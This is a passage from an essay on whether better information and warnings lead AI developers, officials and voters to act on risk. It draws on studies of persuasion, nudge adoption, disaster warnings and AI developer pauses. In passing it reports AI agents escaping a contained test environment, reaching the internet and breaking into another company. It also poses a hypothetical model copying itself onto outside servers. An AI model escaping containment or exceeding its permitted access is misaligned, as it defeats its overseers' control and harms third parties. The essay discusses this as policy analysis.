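| Holding back a model called Mythos | Anthropic | February to June | No |
| First pause in training | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | No |
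| Second pause in training | OpenAI | At most 11 days | No |
| Delay to the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks | No |
| Wait before a new model helps to build better ones | Anthropic | 14 days for each model | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Ongoing | No |
| Longer wait required by law | Nobody yet | 60 to 90 days for each model | It would bind all of them |
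| Limits on how intelligent AI may become | Nobody yet | Until safeguards are good enough | Yes |

This does not fit the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that expects its rivals to race never holds back. But the steps that companies took alone were short, and the longer or stricter ones are still proposals that need a law or an agreement. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

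The companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call to slow down, and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, and its account gives little information about how much Google knew or worried. The releases also don't show how Google responded to Anthropic's delay, because Google must have trained those models earlier.

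The timing, however, suggests that evidence of danger can influence developers. The heads of these companies gave general warnings about extinction in 2023 but did not stop training. OpenAI then paused twice within about three months, each time after its agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. Tan predicted that disasters too small to threaten everyone would not slow the race. The Hugging Face attack did slow at least one leading developer, though only for a few weeks, and it helped change the public position of another company's chief executive.

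Evidence of a specific fault that OpenAI could repair by itself seems to have worked. The company learned that its agents could reach the internet, so it stopped training, cut off their access and started again. Nobody could repair the wider problem this way. If AI systems are improving faster than people can learn to control them, a single company can fix its own test environment and still face the same race when it restarts.

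Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a full pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. An enforceable agreement that included China would address only the first, so it is difficult to say what such an agreement would change. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, the main obstacle is trust, as in a stag hunt. If he wouldn't, he disagrees with supporters of a pause about how dangerous AI is or how much risk its benefits justify, and verifying compliance would not resolve that disagreement.

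### Other reasons for restraint

The companies may also have slowed down for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack changed OpenAI's incentives as well as people's beliefs, because Hugging Face could sue, customers might leave, and OpenAI faced critics in Congress. When a developer's agents break into another company, the developer bears some of the harm itself. OpenAI's pauses ended soon after it fixed its security problems, and ordinary concern about liability and security could explain much of what it did.

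Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way, since no incident prompted it. But protecting a model's weights also protects the company's most valuable asset. And if job applicants prefer companies that take safety seriously, as Amodei says they do, a reputation for restraint helps Anthropic hire. His "race to the top" relies on safety being good for business, so evidence that it benefits Anthropic does not show that his concern is insincere.

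Anthropic's stock-market listing is another possible motive. The company began trading on 19 November, after selling shares worth $81.3 billion in the largest such offering in history, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards.

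In Anthropic's favour, the delay was probably real, as even Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Investors' view of the delay is less clear. The shares rose 7% to 9% on the day of the announcement, depending on the report, but funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay.

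Other critics suspect that the companies want regulation in order to keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, as arguing that rules only firms with large legal teams can follow would let the established companies "close the club behind them". A company's call for regulation is weak evidence either way, because a company that wants to slow down but would fall behind if it did so alone would ask for a law that binds everyone, and so would a company that wants to protect its position. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI openly gives the first reason, arguing that shared standards would stop cautious developers from falling behind.

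Outsiders cannot tell how fast these companies would have moved without any concern for safety. Anthropic is the only source for the original and new dates of its next training run. It alone also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Outside evaluators with full access could check some of this, but not why executives made their choices, since the same executives fear catastrophe and also have lawyers and shareholders to consider.

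Voluntary restraint that puts a developer at a disadvantage would be better evidence of its motives. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If it does so while its rivals are training larger models, a wish to please investors will be a much less convincing explanation. If it ends the delay on schedule, that could mean either that it has made enough progress or that it was under too much pressure to wait longer.

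## Does giving people accurate information change what they do?

Accurate information usually changes behaviour less than the people who provide it expect. OpenAI paused its training after its own agents escaped a test environment, but most information about risk comes from less dramatic sources, such as reports, lessons and news stories. Researchers have tested how this kind of information affects patients, students, consumers and city officials. Facts alone tend to have small effects, and officials often fail to act on evidence even when nobody opposes it.

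### The information deficit model

The information deficit model is the assumption that people fail to accept or act on a risk because they lack facts about it. It is closely associated with the "public understanding of science" movement, named after a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Scientists and governments worried that the public was losing faith in science and might stop paying for it. Surveys showed that many people knew little basic science, which seemed to explain the loss of faith. On this view, people who opposed nuclear power or genetic engineering would accept these technologies once they understood them.

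Some people hope the public will worry less about a technology as it learns more, while people who campaign about AI risk often hope the public will worry more. Both groups assume that people who learn the facts will move towards the experts' view.

The sociologist Brian Wynne, one of the model's best-known critics, studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated their land. Government scientists first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last three weeks, but some lasted for years. The scientists had relied on knowledge of a different type of soil and paid little attention to what the farmers knew about local conditions. The farmers lost confidence in the experts partly because the experts had been wrong and had not listened, so teaching the farmers radiation physics would not have restored that confidence.

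Later surveys support a weak version of the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys tested people's knowledge with true-or-false statements, such as "the oxygen we breathe comes from plants", and asked what they thought of science. After allowing for age, sex and education, people who knew more than about 84% of others had, on average, an attitude to science only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than people with average knowledge.

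The link between knowledge and attitudes depended on the subject. The coefficient was 0.14 for general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole, about zero for attitudes to genetically modified food, and slightly negative for attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics, such as knowing that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, predicted attitudes to modified food better than general knowledge did. If AI is similar, learning how a system can deceive its testers might affect people's views of AI risk more than learning how computers work.

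*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this small positive link between science knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one of 144 countries. But these surveys can't show that knowledge causes the attitudes, because people who already like science may learn more about it.

### When knowledge divides people

Better-informed people can also disagree more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, surveyed 1,540 American adults about the risk from climate change and tested how much science they knew and how well they could reason with numbers. Concern fell very slightly as scores rose, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance explained low concern, the people with the highest scores should have been the most worried.

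The averages hid a split between people with different values. Participants who favoured equality and collective action worried more about climate change than those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. This gap was widest among those who knew the most science and were best with numbers.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that this may be sensible for each person. One voter's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, and if she is wrong, most of the harm falls on other people. But an opinion that offends her friends and colleagues could harm her a lot. She therefore has more reason to fit in than to be right, and if she is good with numbers, she can find better arguments for her group's view.

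This explanation may apply less to a minister or the head of an AI company, whose beliefs can affect what happens to everyone, including themselves. But leaders also have more to lose by disagreeing with their party or investors. Kahan and colleagues conducted a survey, so they did not show that teaching people science polarizes them. Their result is a reason to keep beliefs about AI risk from becoming a sign of political loyalty, not to avoid teaching people about the risk.

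### From intentions to actions

People who accept a fact and decide to act on it may still not act. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The typical person in a treated group had stronger intentions than about 75% of the comparison group, but did better than only about 64% in practice. Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (2025) summarises these results alongside later research.

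The change in intentions may not account for all of the 0.36. In 15 other experiments that barely changed intentions, behaviour still changed by 0.20 standard deviations, so the treatments must also have worked in other ways. In a later analysis of 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 but physical activity by only 0.15. But 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating had results close to Webb and Sheeran's, with intentions changing by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

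These figures cover only experiments that changed people's intentions, so they do not measure how often information changes intentions. They suggest that persuading people is worthwhile, but that much of the effect disappears before people act.

Conner and Norman also review what makes people more likely to act on their intentions. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions were stable over time and 0.27 for those whose intentions were less stable. Competing goals weakened the link in six of nine tests involving physical activity. Similarly, an executive may sincerely intend to test a new model for three more months but also intend to release it before a rival does. On learning that the rival is nearly ready, the executive may cut the testing short.

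### Facts compared with other ways to change behaviour

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews the available meta-analyses to find which approaches best change behaviour. It concludes that attempts to increase knowledge have negligible effects on behaviour, as do attempts to change general attitudes or beliefs. Rewards, practical skills and messages about what other people do have small effects. Habits and social support have medium effects, and making a behaviour easier has a large effect.

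Their vaccination figures show the difference. The last column below converts them into the number of people out of 100 who would get vaccinated, if 30 would have done so anyway.

| Approach | Reported effect | Vaccinated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Give people information | Odds multiplied by 1.04 | 31 |
| Correct misinformation | Odds multiplied by 0.94 | 29 |
| Send manual reminders | Odds multiplied by 0.95 | 29 |
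| Offer money (Covid vaccines only) | Odds multiplied by 1.44 | 38 |
| Provide transport or nearby vaccination sites | Coverage doubled | 60 |

These figures come from an analysis that was unpublished when the review appeared, and the experiments took place in different settings. Opening a clinic may double vaccination rates in a town that had no clinic but have no effect in a city that already has many. Still, the difference between the effects of information and access is too large to ignore.

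Frightening people does not seem to work much better than informing them. Albarracín and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which fear appeals changed behaviour by 0.14 standard deviations. Conspiracy theories also have little effect on behaviour. In 17 samples, belief in Covid conspiracies predicted later risky behaviour with a coefficient of only 0.09, and behaviour affected belief about as strongly.

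The review ranks legal and administrative sanctions among the least effective approaches, which seems to count against regulation as an alternative to persuasion. But this ranking partly depends on how the reviewers sorted the evidence. They count taxes on pollution as a sanction, but taxes on alcohol, which had a very large effect on drinking, as a way to reduce access. Most of the behaviour they studied is also private, which makes it much harder to police than a few AI companies with inspectors inside would be.

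*Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* (Albarracin, 2025) adds that researchers often target knowledge even though it is one of the least effective targets. This suggests that the deficit model still influences what researchers try. The article reuses the effect sizes from the earlier review, so it does not independently confirm them.

The large effects of access also suggest that public understanding may not be *necessary* for safety. More people agree to donate their organs when the form makes donation the default, even if they learn nothing about transplants. Similarly, a company could give its AI agents safe default settings that protect customers who have never heard of misalignment. Somebody would still have to know which settings are safe and be willing to choose them, but this is a much smaller group than the public.

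### What officials do with evidence

Better information about AI might therefore matter most if it reaches officials and executives. Two large studies seem at first to disagree about how much evidence changes what local governments do.

In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes on time. Their towns were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than other towns in the experiment. Because the mayors were chosen at random, the information probably caused the difference. This is good evidence that research can change policy when it reaches someone with the power to use it.

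American cities made much less use of their own evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019. Each tested a "nudge", a small change to a letter or email meant to encourage an action such as paying a bill on time. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested nudge in only 27% of cases.

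These nudges should have been unusually easy to adopt. They were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and officials had cleared political and practical obstacles before the trials began. The evidence also came from each city's own residents, so nobody could object that the nudges had only worked elsewhere.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 30% of the nudges with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those whose estimated effect was negative. They adopted a larger share of the nudges with large effects (38% of the top third, compared with 17% of the bottom third), but this difference could be due to chance.

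Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more.

| Type of message | Trials | Nudges adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city already sent it before the trial | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| The city created it for the trial | 52 | 6 | 12% |

A city that already mailed a letter every month only had to change the wording, while a city with a new letter had to find the staff and time to keep sending it. The low rate for new messages came entirely from cities that stopped sending anything. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. They conclude that organisational inertia is the main explanation, though they can't rule out every hidden difference between the two kinds of trial.

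DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful nudges. The employees said leaders needed to make adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. Their answers fit what the cities did, though employees may find it convenient to blame their bosses.

The Brazilian and American results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions. Hjort and colleagues measured the effect of learning something new by comparing mayors who had received the research with mayors who had not. In the American study, every city department had taken part in a trial, and the researchers asked why only some departments used the results. The Brazilian experiment also informed mayors, who can set priorities, while staff in the American city departments may have needed a superior's support.

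Even in Brazil, only 36% of the municipalities in the experiment used a reminder letter a year later, according to DellaVigna and colleagues. They reanalysed the data and estimated that the information had more influence on towns that already sent taxpayers some kind of message. This is the pattern we would expect from inertia, though they warn that a different model could also explain it.

Other organisations have mixed records. In a study of 132 football manufacturers in Pakistan, listed by DellaVigna and colleagues, researchers provided evidence of a more efficient way to make the balls, but only 14% of the firms went on to produce more than 1,000 balls with it. In China, by contrast, the central government extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. Fewer than a third of 41 trials funded by the US foreign aid agency led to large-scale adoption, according to a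 report on behavioural science for the US National Academies.

These results give another reason why good evidence may not lead to a safe outcome. In the game-theoretic models, people who know what to do fail to do it because they would lose money or power, or because they distrust a rival. A city that stops sending a useful letter has no rival and would benefit from sending it. It stops because nobody has the job of keeping the letters going. Better epistemics could therefore be insufficient for AI safety even if every important actor wanted the same thing and trusted the others.

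Inertia may partly explain which safety measures AI developers and governments adopt first. A company that already tests each model before release can easily add a test for a newly discovered kind of deception. An international inspection system needs new staff, laws and budgets, and someone has to keep it running after the leaders who created it lose interest. The comparison is limited because a tax reminder is a minor matter, while a major AI incident would get the attention of the leaders whose support city employees wanted. But officials have also failed to act on warnings much more urgent than the results of these trials.

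### Telling people about AI risk

A campaign about AI risk can change what people believe, which policies they support and what they do, but changing one does not guarantee changing the others. Suppose volunteers read an article about AI systems that deceive their testers. Researchers could measure beliefs by asking the volunteers how worried they are afterwards, and policy support by asking whether they would favour a 90-day wait before companies use new models for research. To measure action, researchers would have to find out whether the volunteers later wrote to a politician, gave money or changed their vote.

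Research on other subjects suggests that the actions that require the most of people are the hardest to change. In a meta-analysis cited by Albarracín and colleagues, guilt had a correlation of 0.54 with "sharing" behaviour, such as complaining or telling friends about a product, but almost none with buying. They suggest this may be partly because sharing requires less of people. Telling a pollster that governments should slow AI down also requires little. A voter who changes parties over the issue may have to give up the tax or health policies she prefers, and an executive who delays a product gives up revenue.

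A real change in belief could lead to only a small change in action. Suppose a campaign raises concern about AI by 0.4 standard deviations, and 55% of the effect carries over from concern to policy support, then 55% of that from support to action. This is about the same proportion as between intentions and behaviour in Webb and Sheeran's analysis. Policy support would rise by 0.22 standard deviations and action by 0.12. If 10% of people would otherwise have contacted a politician about AI, about 12% would do so after the campaign. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has established that the same proportion applies to AI.

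But two percentage points could matter a lot. In a country with 50 million adults, a campaign that reached everyone would lead a million more people to contact a politician. Albarracín and colleagues call an effect negligible if it multiplies the odds of a behaviour by less than 1.44, but an effect just below that limit could raise participation from 50% to almost 59%. That would be more than enough to win most referendums. Even an effect that would disappoint a doctor with one patient can be very valuable to a government or campaign that reaches millions of people cheaply.

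The content of the information matters too. Albarracín and colleagues found that messages about what other people do have small effects on behaviour, while general education has negligible effects. For instance, students who overestimate how much their classmates drink tend to drink less after learning the truth. These messages contain only facts about other people, which players in a stag hunt also need.

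A message that most experts agree about a risk is also information about what other people believe, and it may be easier to accept than the technical evidence. For AI, an honest message of this kind could cover only the points on which experts agree, since forecasters still disagree about how large the danger is. In the press release *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan says that more information can help resolve the conflict over climate change, but that people must be able to accept evidence without feeling that they are betraying their group.

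The findings about everyday behaviour may also understate how much information can affect major decisions. Conner and Norman report that interventions that changed people's attitudes affected frequent behaviour, such as diet, less than infrequent behaviour, such as cancer screening. A decision to delay a dangerous model is infrequent and deliberate, so it may respond to new beliefs more like screening than like diet. But delaying a model is far more expensive than a medical appointment, which may make the decision harder to change.

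Some information is necessary even though providing more of it has little effect. Albarracín and colleagues still recommend giving basic information to people who know nothing about a behaviour or its purpose. A new vaccination site is useless to someone who has never heard of the vaccine, but another leaflet will do little if nearly everyone already knows about the vaccine. Experiments that measure the effect of an extra leaflet cannot show what would happen if nobody had the basic information.

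DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that if the cities in the American trials had adopted every effective nudge, results such as bill payment would have improved by 2.7 percentage points on average. The actual improvement was only about 0.9 points, mostly because the cities stopped sending new messages that worked. But without the trials, they would have had no reliable way to tell which messages were worth sending.

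## Why do warnings that are received go unanswered?

American cities that ignored the results of their own trials lost little more than some on-time payments, but governments have also ignored warnings of war, floods and epidemics. When the right people receive a warning and still fail to act on it, researchers call this the warning-response gap.

Proctor's (2024) monograph for the US National Intelligence University describes warning as a process meant to prompt and enable an informed response. The process can break down at four stages.

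| Stage | What happens in the town | Would more facts help? |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Nobody inspects the dam | Yes |
| Warning not believed | The mayor thinks the engineer is exaggerating | Often |
| Warning believed but not acted on | The mayor leaves the repair to the next mayor | Probably not |
| Action too weak or too late | The town buys sandbags once the dam is leaking | Sometimes |

Inaction is clearly a failure of knowledge only when a warning is missing or disbelieved. A mayor who expects the dam to fail and leaves the problem to a successor already knows the important fact. A town that acts too late may have been waiting for better evidence or for money.

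The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but Dorn, in *Early and Late Warning by the UN Secretary-General*, finds that in the vast majority of conflicts no warning came at all. Better detection could clearly help in those cases. But forecasts of political crises improved impressively around the turn of the century, and the people who build early-warning systems still complained that decision-makers used them too little.

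### Leaders who hear and do not act

The political scientist Richard Betts thinks the worst intelligence mistakes come most often from the leaders who receive information, and seldom from the people who collect it. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, mainly because of their own psychology. Ambiguous evidence makes the estimates easier to dismiss.

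Betts doubts that reorganising intelligence agencies can keep warnings from going unanswered, because a cure for one failure can cause another. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished analyses had concluded that war was unlikely. That seems to be a reason to show leaders the raw reports, but in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest ones and too little to careful analysis, which contributed to another failure.

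After the 1973 war, reformers wanted Israel to create a central evaluation unit, appoint an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and give civilian intelligence more independence. The United States already had, or had tried, something like each of these, but also failed to foresee the war. Betts argues from cases like these without counting how often leaders rather than analysts were at fault, so his claim about who makes most of the mistakes is an informed judgement.

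A leader who accepts a warning has to decide how to respond, and every option may be expensive or unpopular. This problem is central to the study of preventive diplomacy, which tries to stop conflicts before they turn violent. Specialists agree that prevention needs early warning. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, start from this point and ask why governments miss chances to prevent conflict. A United States Institute of Peace paper found some preventive successes in the first decade after the Cold War, but more missed opportunities.

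*Re-casting the Warning-Response-Problem* (Meyer and colleagues, 2010) treats the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion. Meyer, De Franco and Otto develop this approach in *Warning about War* (2020), which examines when people notice, believe and act on warnings of conflict. On this view, a warning's effect depends on who gives it, what they ask for, how open the recipient is and whether the warning is correct.

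In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argues that leaders usually have plenty of general warnings, but these are rarely enough. Leaders act when a warning is specific and they are already receptive to it. A minister can do little with a warning that terrorists may attack an airport, but the police can act if they have the names of four men and the date of their flight. Similarly, OpenAI paused its training after its own agents escaped, although its leaders had been discussing the general danger for years.

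### Why most alarms are false

Leaders also have a sensible reason to doubt warnings. When a threat is rare, even a good warning system usually gives false alarms. Suppose a government faces 1,000 situations that might turn into an attack, and 20 of them do. Its warning system catches 90% of the real threats and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. The government would then receive 116 alarms, of which 98 would be false.

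| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 16%, so a minister who ignores them all will be right more than five times out of six. Betts repeats a story about an official in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. He said he was wrong only twice. If he gave one answer a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but he missed both world wars.

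The minister should still respond to many of these alarms. If a response always prevents the damage, it is worth making whenever the damage would cost more than about 6.4 times as much as the response (116 divided by 18). The damage from an invasion or a pandemic easily exceeds that. But in about five cases out of six, the minister will have spent money to prevent something that was not going to happen.

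Those false alarms can damage the credibility of whoever raised them. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues. According to a scholar cited by Betts, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to influence them.

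Better epistemics can help a great deal with this problem, but reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more threats. If the system in the example caught every threat but still gave a false alarm in 10% of quiet cases, its alarms would be right only 17% of the time. If it still caught 90% of threats but gave a false alarm in only 1% of quiet cases, they would be right about 65% of the time. Adding a second system of the original quality would help nearly as much, provided its errors were independent of the first's. When both systems gave an alarm, they would be right about 62% of the time. For AI, this is a reason to have outside evaluators repeat a company's test when it gives an alarming result, rather than only running more tests.

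### Hurricane Pam

It is easier to see what goes wrong after a good warning in the case of Hurricane Katrina than in a surprise attack, because no enemy was trying to hide the storm.

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials spent about a week planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans and killed about 60,000 people. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had not responded to an early request to fund the exercise. Its new director, Joe Allbaugh, visited New Orleans in the spring of 2001 and was surprised to find that there was no federal plan for a catastrophic hurricane there. He asked for a proposal that August, but the exercise did not take place for almost three years.

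The planners had not finished their work when Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. The storm devastated an area the size of the United Kingdom and killed more than 1,500 people, according to *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The committee found that Pam and other exercises had put officials at every level on notice of what such a storm could do, and that Louisiana should have thought more about filling the gaps in federal funding for Pam.

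Officials had plenty of short-term warning too. Over the weekend before the storm, the director of the National Hurricane Center called the governors of the affected states, which he had done only once before in 33 years. A federal analysis group reported that the levees might break. FEMA warned in its own slides that the effects could be worse than Pam's. The hurricane then arrived when and where forecasters had predicted.

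So the main failure came after the warning. Officials had years to prepare but did not finish, and their response in the last few days was too weak. In additional views printed with the report, some committee members wrote that the White House had known long before Katrina that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe. The committee as a whole did not adopt this as a finding.

But the warnings also saved lives. Most people in New Orleans left before the storm. Many of those who stayed had no car, and could not act on the forecast unless somebody had arranged a bus.

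### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. The report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. The care system for elderly and disabled people was one weak point. Officials accepted the findings and set up a programme to act on them, but in 2018 and 2019 the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, the government had completed work on only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons.

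The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined how the country prepared for a pandemic between June 2009 and January 2020. It took more than 200 witness statements on this and heard 68 witnesses, according to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations. Its report *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) discusses what followed the country's pandemic exercises under the heading "A lack of action".

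Cygnus is a less clear case of inaction than Pam because it tested Britain's readiness for influenza rather than a coronavirus. The government's influenza plan shaped its early response to Covid. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted this reliance on influenza. Implementing all 22 lessons would have helped care homes and hospitals, but it would not have given Britain a plan to stop a coronavirus from spreading. Better knowledge might have produced one, so this part of the failure counts in favour of better epistemics.

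In its second report, the UK's Covid Inquiry described the four UK governments' response to the virus as often "too little, too late". It found that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do, according to Healthcare Management's *UK did 'too little, too late', says Covid Inquiry*.

The inquiry recommends that after each future exercise, governments publish their findings within three months and a plan of specific steps within six. This would be a useful improvement in epistemics, because outsiders could see which lessons officials had not acted on. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so outsiders could not check its progress before then. But after publishing a plan, a government can still move the staff working on it to the next emergency.

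### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians may neglect disaster preparation because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in each county with its results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no significant effect on votes.

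Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. By these figures, a president who spent $27 million on relief would gain about 1,000 votes. Spending the same amount on preparedness would prevent about $400 million of damage but gain no measurable number of votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

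The $15 is an average, and the government may already have paid for the most urgent projects, so the next one would probably return less. But even a return of a few dollars would make the imbalance hard to justify.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not shared benefits such as clearing debris. A farmer who receives a cheque after a drought knows what the government has done for him, but a family whose house did not flood may never learn that a new flood wall protected it.

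Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the opposite. Participants also rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. The governor gained 3.3 times as much support when the money went to prevention as when it went to relief. In referendums on disaster preparedness, voters approved 9 of 11 measures (82%), compared with 75% of all similar referendums.

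The two studies can both be right. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, while Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what a governor had spent and asked how they would vote. Real voters rarely have that information, because journalists cover rescues far more than flood walls. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If voters want prevention and politicians don't know it, better information could make preparation more popular with both. However, the survey used volunteers rather than a random sample, and people support a hypothetical tax rise more readily than a real one.

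### Warnings that worked

Katrina and Covid are famous because they were disasters. Cynthia Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside a government, since a "non-event attracts no attention". Some even look like mistakes, as when analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because surprise is no longer possible.

Studying only disasters also makes leaders look more foolish than they were. In the example with 1,000 situations, a historian who examined only the 20 attacks would find that an alarm came before 18 of them, so leaders would seem to have ignored a system that was right 90% of the time. But the leaders had also heard the 98 false alarms, so only 16% of the alarms they heard were right.

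The Battle of Midway, which Dahl contrasts with the attack on Pearl Harbor six months earlier, was a clear intelligence success. In May 1942, American codebreakers learned that Japan planned to attack a place its messages called AF. They suspected this was the American base at Midway, so they had the base report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the codebreakers and sent his aircraft carriers to wait near Midway. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the battle.

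The warning named a place and an approximate date, the codebreakers had found a way to check it, and Nimitz was willing to listen. He also commanded the ships he needed, and the United States was already at war, so he did not have to persuade voters, rivals or other governments that a response was justified. People who warn about AI will rarely reach someone so willing and able to act.

### Who would respond to a warning about AI?

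AI developers have put much more work into detecting danger than into responding to it together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reviews company safety policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under these policies, when a model passes a certain level of ability in, say, cyberattacks, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. Mengesha argues that the policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies, governments and others would do together if prevention failed.

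Suppose a model copies itself to computers outside the company that built it but cannot improve itself any further. The company's safety team detects this, and the chief executive believes the report. But the copies are running on a cloud provider's servers, and the provider may not know whether it should shut those servers down and cut off its other customers. Competitors may not know whether to check their own models, and a government agency may not know whether it has the authority to give orders. They could all believe the warning and still spend the first few days working out who should do what.

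Mengesha thinks externalities lead companies to underinvest in this kind of preparation. Suppose a response team costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents an average of $100 million of damage, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. The developer will not pay for the team, even if it believes these figures. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a precise public commitment limits them when they negotiate with regulators or compete with rivals.

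Mengesha's remedy is a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would name the threshold for action, the steps to take and the resources set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to act first. Organisations might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

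Most of this is information, so work on epistemics has a clear role after a warning as well as before it. A cloud provider that has read a developer's plan knows what to expect, and if the developer has also read the provider's plan, the two are closer to common knowledge. An agreed threshold could also protect people who respond to a false alarm, because they could point to the plan they were following. The threshold would still have to be a good one, since Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms would create pressure to relax it.

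The bond changes the payoffs, which information cannot do. If the developer in the example would lose a $20 million bond for failing to provide the response team, the team would become worth its cost. Mengesha suggests that transparency without legal commitments may be enough to improve coordination substantially, but the paper is conceptual and offers no new data to support this. Its own account of why companies underinvest suggests that the bond would matter a lot.

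The registry could start with a few willing companies and regular exercises, without waiting for a global agreement. Mengesha admits that organisations might file detailed plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Exercises would expose some of these plans. But the Pam and Cygnus exercises exposed serious weaknesses that officials still had not fixed when the real disasters came.

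## How long does public concern last, and does it move policy?

When voters are paying attention, officials have more reason to fix the weaknesses that an exercise exposes, but voters rarely pay attention to one problem for long. They can worry about a problem for decades while paying attention to it only now and then, and politicians seem to respond more to attention than to worry.

### Why attention fades

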